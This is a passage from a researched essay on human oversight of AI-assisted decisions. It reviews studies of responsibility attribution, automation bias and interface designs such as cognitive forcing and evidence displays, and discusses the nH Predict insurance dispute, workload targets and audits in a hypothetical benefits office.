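Two studies from 2026 measured how ordinary people divide responsibility after an AI-assisted decision goes wrong. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three versions of a fictional legal case. In every version, the decision gave too little weight to mitigating information. The versions differed in how much of the work the AI system did and how much it left to a human reviewer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own (psychological ownership), how far she could have influenced or corrected it (control), and how responsible she and the AI were. The table gives the averages.

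| What the AI did | Reviewer's ownership | Reviewer's control | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.66 | 5.07 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject | 4.70 | 3.94 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.88 | 3.32 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

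The effects were large: the version people read explained 39 per cent of the variation in their ratings of the reviewer's responsibility and 72 per cent of the variation in their ratings of the AI's. The reviewer's responsibility fell most between the first version and the second, although in the second she could still examine the evidence and reject the recommendation. Many participants may have thought that a person who approves a recommendation is less responsible than one who reaches the same conclusion alone. If so, people will sympathise with a caseworker who says that the system decided, even when she could have overridden it.

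The study cannot show which feature of the versions caused the difference, because the AI's function, the reviewer's authority and her opportunities to intervene all changed together. The results for ownership and control are weaker still. People who rated these higher also held the reviewer more responsible, but the questions closely repeated what they had just read in the case descriptions. Liu and Li acknowledge that the answers may show only that people had understood the text. They also could not establish why 18 of the 318 original records were missing from the analysis. Their measure of responsibility combined blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors.

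*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two online experiments with 780 people in total. Participants read about a hospital where an AI triage system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. They rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

In the first experiment (260 people), the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Responsibility ratings differed little between the first two conditions. Removing her control changed the ratings of her responsibility by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and those of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. Ratings of the AI system stayed about the same in all three conditions.

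The second experiment (520 people) also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more. This effect accounts for only about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in their respective ratings, which is small by the usual standards, although the abstract calls it pronounced. Blame for the nurse did not detectably change when others had set up the system badly, as Elish's account would predict. From Meier and colleagues, one might instead expect the extra blame for the board to reduce hers.

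The results of the two studies are compatible. Observers seem to blame a person less when her official role is smaller, but not when bad design makes the same role harder to perform. If so, they would still blame the caseworker, whose role looks substantial on paper, even if bad design made it hard to perform. But the studies differ in so many other ways that only an experiment varying both the official role and the design could confirm this.

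Such ratings measure what people think about blame and do not establish who is responsible. Kneer and Christen's participants blamed an AI pilot, although philosophers broadly agree that such systems are not appropriate targets of moral blame. If most people would blame the caseworker, she has reason to expect that her supervisor will too, but that does not mean she deserves the blame.

### Diffused responsibility in clinical advice

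Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, use "diffusion" differently from Bandura. They mean that several candidates for responsibility are plausible, however responsible they feel. Their example is a "digital tumor board", breast cancer software of the kind that Zeiser describes. In a conventional tumour board, specialists such as oncologists, radiologists and surgeons discuss a patient and agree on a treatment. With the software, the candidates also include its developers, the company that supplies it and the hospital that runs it.

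Suppose the software recommends surgery for a patient whose health makes an operation too risky, and the operation harms her. Bleher and Braun separate three questions about the case. The causal question is where the error arose, which might be in the training data, the algorithm or the doctor's use of the software. The moral question is who deserves blame. They imagine a doctor who disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the software had always been right before, and ask whether it would be fair to hold only the doctor accountable. The legal question is who must pay. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, but a patient can also sue the attending physician personally for malpractice.

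The person blamed for an error can be different from the person responsible for it. If biased training data caused the error and the attending physician had no way to discover the bias, but only she is sued, she is serving as a moral crumple zone.

Bleher and Braun argue that diffusion becomes a responsibility gap only if people manage it badly, and that it can even be an opportunity to share responsibility more fairly. They want hospitals to monitor and control the software, and to involve patients and staff in its design. They also call for "fault management", which includes complaint procedures and arrangements for sharing the cost of compensation. Sharing the cost would help the patient without ruining one doctor, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to correct the training data. Involving more people could also let each assume that someone else was checking, so each would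 need a specific task. Even then, an error that nobody could have foreseen might leave no one to blame, so good management can limit responsibility gaps but probably not rule them out.

### Telling the two errors apart

In a hypothetical case, two caseworkers, Ruth and Maya, each approve an AI system's recommendation to suspend a payment. Both suspensions turn out to be wrong, and both caseworkers tell the claimant that the system decided. The computer logs look the same. To judge whether each woman deserves blame, an investigator could ask whether she could have known that the suspension was wrong, whether she could have stopped it, and what she would have had to give up to do so.

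Ruth had read a letter in the file that explained the suspicious bank transfer. She had used the override form before and knew it worked. She had the six minutes needed to fill it in, and nobody in her office minds overrides. She could have known and acted with little effort or risk, so she is wrong to blame the machine.

Maya's claimant had a high score because he had recently moved, but nobody had told her that moving raises the score. Her screen did not show his bank records. She had five minutes for the case, the form takes four, and her manager had dismissed two colleagues for overriding too often. She had little chance of discovering the mistake and would have risked her job by acting on a suspicion. If the office records the case as human error, it is using her as a moral crumple zone.

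The investigator should then ask the same questions about Maya's manager. If the supplier had sent him a report on the score's errors and he could have given his staff more time by accepting a longer queue, he bears much of the blame. The investigator may also need to look further back. If Maya had skipped a training session about changes of address, she could have known after all.

The burden of acting is the hardest of the three to weigh, because it is a matter of degree. Suppose Maya had seen a letter like the one in Ruth's file but still feared for her job. She could then have known and acted, and whether her fear excuses her depends partly on how much the claimant stood to lose. A week's delay is easier to excuse than an eviction. She also had less risky options than an override. She could have recorded her doubts in the file and told the claimant that she had approved the suspension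 herself and how to appeal.

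## Interface features and their effect on the user's judgement

A better screen could have shown Maya the claimant's bank records and the fact that moving house raises the score. Designers have also tried to change how people use such information, for example by making them think before they see the advice or by giving them evidence instead of a recommendation.

An interface feature can change users' accuracy, their reliance on the advice and their awareness of agency, but these do not always improve together. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. For example, a screen that led caseworkers to reject half of all recommendations at random would reduce over-reliance, but with a good tool it would also cause more mistakes.

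### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the user think before she sees or accepts the advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose there. In one version, the caseworker reads the file, records whether she would suspend the payment, and only then sees the recommendation. This should help with self-control, because she cannot approve out of habit, and with epistemic access, because she has to look at the file. It also gives her a judgement of her own to compare with the tool's.

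Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported an early success in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people in the US and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

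When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its advice chose the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time and the one it suggested 64 per cent of the time. With the forcing steps, these figures were 27 and 48 per cent. People without the AI got 49 per cent right on the same questions, so the forcing steps recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

Forcing improved people's answers to the questions with wrong advice, but their accuracy over all the questions was about the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). The improvement should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, so people seem to have lost most of the gain on the other questions. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent.

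The steps also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the advice was wrong, the steps raised the share of answers that gave both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 per cent among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could easily be chance.

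### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, expected that doctors, too, would benefit from making their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. They recruited 48 people and called them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers said the system had been 96 per cent accurate in tests, but they had set it to be right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

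Judging before seeing the advice made no detectable difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.716). In the last of the four blocks, participants who judged first got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The difference between the groups varied significantly over the blocks (p = 0.037), but Schlicker and colleagues report no separate test for the last one. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that block, so its gap alone could be due to chance. The trial does not support judging first, but it is only weak evidence that doing so reduces accuracy.

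The last block was also unusual because the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down. And when an AI is always wrong about a question with two possible answers, it contradicts every correct first judgement and confirms every mistaken one.

The first answers of participants who judged before seeing the AI's advice stayed about as accurate throughout, and in the last block these participants would have done better to keep them. But their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the figure of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

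A person who judges first still needs a way to decide which answer to believe when the AI disagrees. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could often decide by looking at the photograph again, because the AI's list of recognised ingredients left out one that was plainly on the plate. The doctors saw only "normal" or "abnormal", and could do little except replay a sound they had already judged. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Judging first may help only under the same condition. The paper also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

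Making a judgement before seeing an AI's advice can also lead people to underuse good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who had judged first made less use of an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

So the step might help a caseworker whose screen shows the bank transfer that raised the score, because she can search the file for a letter that explains the transfer. If the screen shows only the score, she is in much the same position as the doctors.

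### Delays, advice on request and shown uncertainty

Delaying the AI's advice gives the user time to form her own view, though she may not use it that way. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants in the delay group saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Such a delay would take up a twentieth of a caseworker's ten minutes, and she could spend it looking at something else.

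Giving advice only on request seems well suited to keeping users aware of their agency, since they decide whether to consult the tool. It performed about as well as the other forcing steps. But users can ask every time, and asking does not make them critical of the answer. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people consulted a chatbot only when they wanted to, and usually followed it even when it was wrong.

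Showing users how uncertain a tool is should improve their epistemic access, because they learn which advice to check. But in a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low did no better than those who saw an explanation without the percentage.

Showing the caseworker a percentage instead of a flag can matter when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, because it lets her apply her own threshold.

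The figure must also be right for the case she is deciding. An accuracy rate from old tests can mislead people once a system starts to fail, as it may have misled the doctors. A system can also report high confidence in a wrong answer on a single case. Le and colleagues tested participants partly on houses whose prices their model had predicted wrongly but with little uncertainty.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

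Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation is often the problem. He imagines two friends with good judgement. One always announces the right decision and defends it. The other asks what you plan to do, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention. Of more than 100 people at one of his talks, only three preferred the first friend.

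Miller thinks that most decision-support tools explain why their own answer is right. In his view, this does little for a user who has a different answer in mind, and it takes control away from her because she cannot choose which options to examine. People also tend to fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it. He proposes that the user name the hypotheses and the tool supply evidence for and against each. For example, a caseworker could ask what evidence suggests that a claimant is hiding income, that the claimant made an honest mistake on a form, or that nothing is wrong.

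Le and colleagues, who include Miller, built such a tool with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The weight is positive if the fact is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if the fact is less common. Adding the weight to the logarithm of the earlier odds gives the logarithm of the new odds.

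Suppose one claim in ten is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 9. An unexplained bank transfer appears in 40 per cent of fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of sound ones. A recent change of address appears in 20 per cent of fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of sound ones. Each sign's weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its two percentages, which gives the transfer a weight of 2 and the change of address a weight of 1. Together they multiply the odds by 2³, or 8, which raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 per cent.

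Le and colleagues also allow for a user who gives some facts less weight than the model does. In their example, a clinician examining an image of a patient's skin should ignore dense hair, however much weight the model gives it. A caseworker who ignored the change of address would put the probability of fraud at about 31 per cent. Her estimate would be less accurate if people who move do commit more fraud, but she might think it unfair to count the move against anyone.

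Adding the weights is correct only if the facts are independent both among fraudulent claims and among sound ones. Someone who has just moved may have received a large transfer to pay a deposit, and adding both weights would then count the move twice.

In the main experiment, 302 lay people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between how likely people thought their answers were to be right and whether they were right, so a lower score is better.

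| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The evidence for the model's answer, without the answer | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| The evidence for and against every answer | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The third group made slightly better judgements than the other two and took no longer. The second group often ignored the evidence, probably because they could not tell which price it supported.

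Showing users evidence for every price instead of the model's answer reduced their agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and with right answers by about 7. This helps overall when the model is wrong half of the time. If the same rates held for a better model, it would do more harm than good once the model was right in more than about three-quarters of cases. Buçinca and colleagues' simulated AI was right in exactly three-quarters of cases, and the gains and losses from cognitive forcing roughly cancelled out. People might treat a better model differently, but an office with a very accurate tool should not assume that hiding its conclusion will reduce mistakes.

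Evidence can mislead users, just as recommendations can. In a house-pricing experiment, the evidence for one house pointed firmly to the wrong price, and all of the participants chose that price. The experiment was limited to lay people and a task with only three possible answers. When Cabitza and colleagues gave physicians evidence on both sides, the physicians liked being able to reflect on it but were no more accurate.

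Miller intends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by people who have time to explore their options. Suspending a claimant's income has high stakes, but the caseworker makes such decisions all day.

### Software that questions the user

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the recommendation and adding a second program, a reflection machine, that questions the decision the user is about to make. It might show a doctor data that fit badly with her plan, or give her a counterargument. Haselager and colleagues worry that human oversight can otherwise become a formality.

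This design most directly affects answerability. Suppose the caseworker is about to suspend a payment because of an unexplained transfer, and she sees a question on the screen about whether she has read the letter that arrived on Tuesday. She has a reason to stop if she has not read it. If she has, she can say why it did not change her mind and later give the claimant the same explanation.

The proposal has had little testing. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) drew on Socratic questioning to sort the questions that such a program could ask in a clinic. They discussed the result briefly with two medical and three educational researchers. Those conversations cannot show whether doctors who answer the questions make better decisions.

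Some evidence from other tasks suggests that the type of question affects the user's judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested different prompts on people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Over-reliance was lowest with prompts that made people examine the plan's assumptions and highest with prompts that asked "what if". Danry and colleagues found that people judged better when an AI framed its explanations as questions.

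If the caseworker had to answer a question only when she rejected a recommendation, the question would make agreement easier, as the override form does. Jongsma and Sand's symmetrical burden of proof would require a question whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation. If the same question appeared forty times a week, she would probably stop reading it.

### Socratic systems

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, extends the idea to the AI assistants that he expects people to need in every part of life. He argues that as choices multiply, people who refuse help from AI may become ineffective, which he calls a loss of agency. People who accept it may lose autonomy, by which he means ownership of their judgements, because whoever designs the defaults and words the options will increasingly determine what they choose.

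Koralus thinks that questions can change people's minds without taking away their ownership of their views. For example, people who believe that knowledge is justified true belief might consider whether someone knows the time if she looks at a stopped watch at noon and it happens to say noon. Most people say no, and many then doubt the definition. Their new view is their own, whether the question occurred to them or came from a philosopher or a machine, because they changed their minds by their own standards.

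He calls the goal erotetic equilibrium, after the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. She must respond to the questions that arise, but she does not have to consider them all, which would take too long. A caseworker's decision to suspend every payment with a high score is not in equilibrium if she would abandon it when asked about people who have just moved. The judgements of those cadets who adopted one moral recommendation and then its opposite were probably not in equilibrium either.

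He models the ideal system on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student faces the main questions about a subject but does not try to persuade her of a particular answer. The student may never find out what the tutor thinks.

Someone still has to choose the questions an AI system asks. Koralus admits that manipulative rhetoric can take the form of questions, and that a tutor's own view guides which ones she raises. He replies that the system must aim at the truth, and that the lists of questions should come from many communities of inquirers and change as those communities learn. In a benefits office, a list that came only from the fraud department might contain ten questions about hidden income and none about rent. Claimants' advisers could supply the missing questions, though officials would have to agree on how many a caseworker can answer in ten minutes.

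Koralus presents an argument and outlines a design but does not report a trial. As an early sign that his aim is realistic, he cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment shows that an AI can change what people believe, but not that they own the new belief in his sense.

His objection to simply handing people answers has more direct support than the rest of his case. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola has found that when an AI gives people direct answers, they later rely on it more and detect fewer errors. If so, a tool that improves a caseworker's decisions this month could make her worse at catching its errors next month. Withholding the answer might prevent that, but this leaves open whether questions would serve her better than evidence or no help at all.

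### Knowing what one's part is

The trials by Buçinca, Le and Schlicker and their colleagues measured accuracy and reliance. Buçinca and colleagues also asked about trust, preference and difficulty, and Schlicker and colleagues about trust and confidence. None of them reports whether people believed that they could reject the advice and that the choice was theirs. The trials therefore don't show how awareness of agency is affected by judging first, delays, advice on request, confidence figures or evidence for each hypothesis, though Miller recommends the last of these partly because it leaves the user in control. Users' confidence is a poor substitute for a measure of that awareness. The doctors who judged first could see that they were free to keep their answers, and many evidently changed correct ones anyway.

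The drone experiment, which restricted people's options, measured how responsible they felt. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas and colleagues instead held workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience of marking students' work. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants started by marking every answer again. They later called this inefficient, and many found it frustrating. They were unsure what their responsibilities were, and one said the layout of the answers had drawn her back into her old marking habits. Another thought the role would have been clearer if she had known more about the AI. One group felt that somebody other than the AI had to be responsible for the marks.

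The participants then drew the screens they would have liked. They sorted the answers so that they could start with unusual ones, those from students about to fail, or those the AI was least confident about. They added progress bars and figures showing what their corrections had changed. Two groups removed the "accept" button from individual answers, because it tempted them to mark everything.

Making the AI's recommendation the default on the caseworker's screen would be a mistake. In the marking exercise, the points the AI awarded stood unless someone changed them. If suspensions also stood unless the caseworker objected, the system would no longer be advisory.

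Some participants wanted the AI to look and behave like a colleague with whom they could discuss the answers and share responsibility. One said that sharing responsibility made her feel safer in her decisions. Such a design might make the work more pleasant, but the AI cannot take any of the blame, and Faas and colleagues warn that human-like features may increase over-reliance. The workshops show what 12 people wanted after a short exercise. Nobody has tested whether their paper mock-ups would help users find more errors.

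### Redesigning the caseworker's screen

A new screen for the caseworker would replace the recommendation "suspend payment" with the probability of fraud and the facts that raise or lower it, each linked to the bank record or letter it comes from. It would show similar evidence for an honest mistake and for a valid claim. Le and colleagues' results support showing evidence for every hypothesis, and the links should make checking less work than investigating the claim from the beginning. If the tool is right about nine claims in ten, however, leaving out its conclusion could make decisions less accurate. The office should first try both versions on old claims whose correct outcome it knows. Even if they do equally well, the new one has the advantage that the caseworker makes the value judgement involved in suspending payment.

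On some claims, picked at random, the caseworker would record her own view before seeing the tool's assessment. The evidence that this improves her decisions is mixed, but comparing the two answers would help the office notice when the tool fails. In the example where the tool is right on 90 claims in 100 and the caseworker on 80, they disagree on 26. If the tool's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, they would disagree on half. In the heart-sound trial, few doctors noticed the AI's decline, but a hospital could have seen it in the records by comparing the doctors' first answers with the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures. A sample of claims is enough to detect them and leaves the caseworker more time for her other files.

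A single question would replace the override form, and she would answer it in a sentence whether she suspended or continued the payment. The question would be about an assumption behind the assessment, such as whether anything in the file suggests that the transfer was not income. The experiment on writing plans supports asking about assumptions, though its setting was very different from a benefits office. Requiring an answer for either decision would at least make disagreeing with the assessment no harder than agreeing. Her answer would also give the claimant a better explanation than "the score was high".

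After each decision, the screen would confirm what had happened to the payment and later show whether the claimant had appealed and won. Workshop participants wanted to see the effect of their corrections, and a caseworker needs this evidence to know that her overrides work. This change is the most directly aimed at awareness of agency, but also the least tested. The office could test it by asking staff, before and after the change, whether they believe they can reject the tool's assessment.

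She would see the most uncertain claims first, as several workshop participants wanted, but mixed with some high-confidence ones, because the tool's worst mistakes may be among those. The screen would have no artificial delay. The new steps also take time, and if the office added them without extending the ten minutes, she would have less time to read the file.

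## Workplace rules and laws that give the decision to a person

A clearer screen is little help to a caseworker if her manager marks her down whenever she disagrees with the tool. Targets, caseloads and disciplinary rules also determine whether she makes the decision, and an organisation can use them to take back the authority it has formally given her. One of the best-documented disputes of this kind concerns health insurance in the United States.

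### The nH Predict dispute

The company naviHealth manages nursing-home care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought it in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, gives descriptive advice. It compares each patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how long she will stay in a nursing home. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a naviHealth spokesman as saying the predictions "are estimates only".

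People formally decide whether the insurer keeps paying. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, can approve a longer stay, but only doctors can deny coverage. A coordinator who cannot tell whether a stay is medically necessary refers the case to a doctor. The company says the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use its forecast to plan the patient's return home and to help schedule case reviews.

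Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported in 2023, in a series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, that naviHealth had set its coordinators a target for how long patients stayed. Internal documents showed that stays had to be within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted in 2022, and within less than 1 per cent in 2023. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so in 2022 ten patients with a predicted total of 100 days could stay up to 103 days between them. Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including this one.

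UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors would look into the reasons when someone missed it.

Such a target could be a fair check on the algorithm if a company applies it to all its patients together, but very unfair to a coordinator if applied to that employee's patients alone. Suppose a coordinator has 27 patients, as one of those STAT interviewed did, and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each, or 459 in total. The target allows fewer than five extra days among them. If the predictions are right on average but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, the standard deviation of the total is 8 × √27, or about 42 days. The coordinator would then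 miss the target about 46 per cent of the time by chance alone. These chance differences nearly cancel out across a whole company, but a coordinator could meet the target reliably only by getting some patients out sooner.

If the former employees are right, the target penalised coordinators for approving more days, which was the only power they had. The doctors had the final say, but STAT reports that they followed the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time. A supervisor told employees that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Effective oversight requires the same person to have both power and knowledge. Here the people who knew the patients may have been afraid to press for more time, while a doctor who could have granted it may not have read the file. This evidence comes from internal documents and a few former employees,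 so it cannot show how often either happened.

### What the court has decided

Patients and their families sued the company in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract to continue. The remaining question is whether the company followed its own insurance documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims. The court will not decide whether any patient deserved more care.

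In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI review board oversaw it. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers records of coordinators' evaluations, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. The judge found these records relevant to the case but explicitly put off deciding whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

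The company denies that it does, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again rejects nearly all of the allegations. The families want to represent everyone whose coverage ended because of nH Predict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. These dates may have moved, because the court's later *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the families' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. In the autumn the case was still heading towards that stage, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. No court has found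 that the algorithm took the place of a doctor.

### Authority, time and information

A penalty for overriding changes what a conscientious official will do, even if it leaves her formal powers alone. The caseworker's threshold for suspending a payment, H / (H + L), weighs the harm of a wrongful suspension (H) against the loss from a missed fraud (L). If she also expects an override to cost her K, she will accept a recommendation to suspend when the probability of fraud, p, satisfies

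p > (H − K) / (H + L)

She considers a wrongful suspension four times as bad as a missed fraud. If she minds the penalty for rejecting a recommendation as much as two missed frauds, her threshold for suspending falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If she minds it as much as four missed frauds, she accepts every recommendation. In both cases, the penalty stops her decisions from reflecting how bad she thinks each error is, even though her view of the errors hasn't changed.

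A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides good field evidence that people use such authority well. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the county's records.

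Giving a person the authority to override a tool can also do harm. Kentucky made release without a cash payment the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated as low or moderate risk, but let judges override that default. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode it more often for Black defendants with a moderate score than for white defendants with a similar one. An office that protects overrides therefore still has to check who benefits from them.

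A person needs time to find a reason to disagree. The coordinator with 27 patients told STAT that the number had risen to 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that cuts the time for each patient from about 89 minutes to 60, including records, meetings and calls to families. A lawsuit against Cigna, another insurer, alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent three million people.

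Experiments support giving people more time, though the tasks tested were small. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that extra time helped people move away from an AI system's wrong answer. An office can't work out from such results how many minutes a benefits claim needs. It could find out by asking experienced staff to review a sample of old claims without a time limit, then measuring how much accuracy they lose when limited to twenty minutes or ten.

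Independent information means evidence about the case that does not come from the tool. The coordinators had medical notes, and they could talk to patients and nursing homes. But according to STAT, a training document told them that if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, they should point out that the algorithm compared the patient with similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the question was meant to draw out evidence, but it also makes the forecast a presumption that others must rebut. That presumption is hard to defend when the database records how long earlier patients stayed, since some may have left because they could no longer pay.

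### Training, names and reasons

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Some kinds of training look more promising than others. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The result is tentative because the group was so small, but it suggests that a benefits office should train staff on claims that the tool got wrong, instead of just warning them that it makes mistakes.

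Naming the person who decides may make her more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on automation. Participants accountable for other things did not improve in the same way, so it matters what the person is accountable for. Naming her in the file also makes it easy to turn her into a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over, so the file should also name the managers who set her working conditions.

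Requiring written reasons raises a similar problem. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews studies of people who expected to justify themselves. They think more self-critically if they learn of this duty before they form a view, and if their audience cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision but has opinions they do not know. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to move towards it, and a coordinator who had to explain every extra day to a manager with a 1 per cent target knew what the manager wanted.

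When officials must give reasons only for overriding a recommendation, as the Home Office reportedly requires for IPIC, they can also infer that whoever reviews their decisions wants them to accept it. Requiring reasons for every decision would remove that signal, but there is little direct evidence on whether doing so improves AI-assisted decisions.

### Checking decisions that nobody contests

Appeals are a poor substitute for an audit. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and HEALTH CARE un-covered notes that many people have repeated this as a 90 per cent error rate. But the complaint also puts the share of patients who appealed at only about 0.2 per cent. Out of 10,000 denials, that makes 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 20 appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, because people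 with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

A small random sample would settle this. If independent reviewers decided 200 denials again without seeing the original recommendation, the share they reversed would usually be within about seven percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200)) of the share they would reverse if they reviewed every denial. The office should sample approvals as well. To see whether the official's overrides help, it should also compare decisions in which she followed the tool with those in which she did not.

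Audits can also enforce obedience to an AI system's forecast. At naviHealth, according to STAT, managers audited coordinators' conversations with patients and nursing homes to keep discharges on schedule. An audit protects an official's judgement only if the auditors check whether her decision was right, rather than whether it matched the forecast. Such audits can find errors, but their effect on how well officials decide with an AI system is largely untested.

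### When a score is itself the decision

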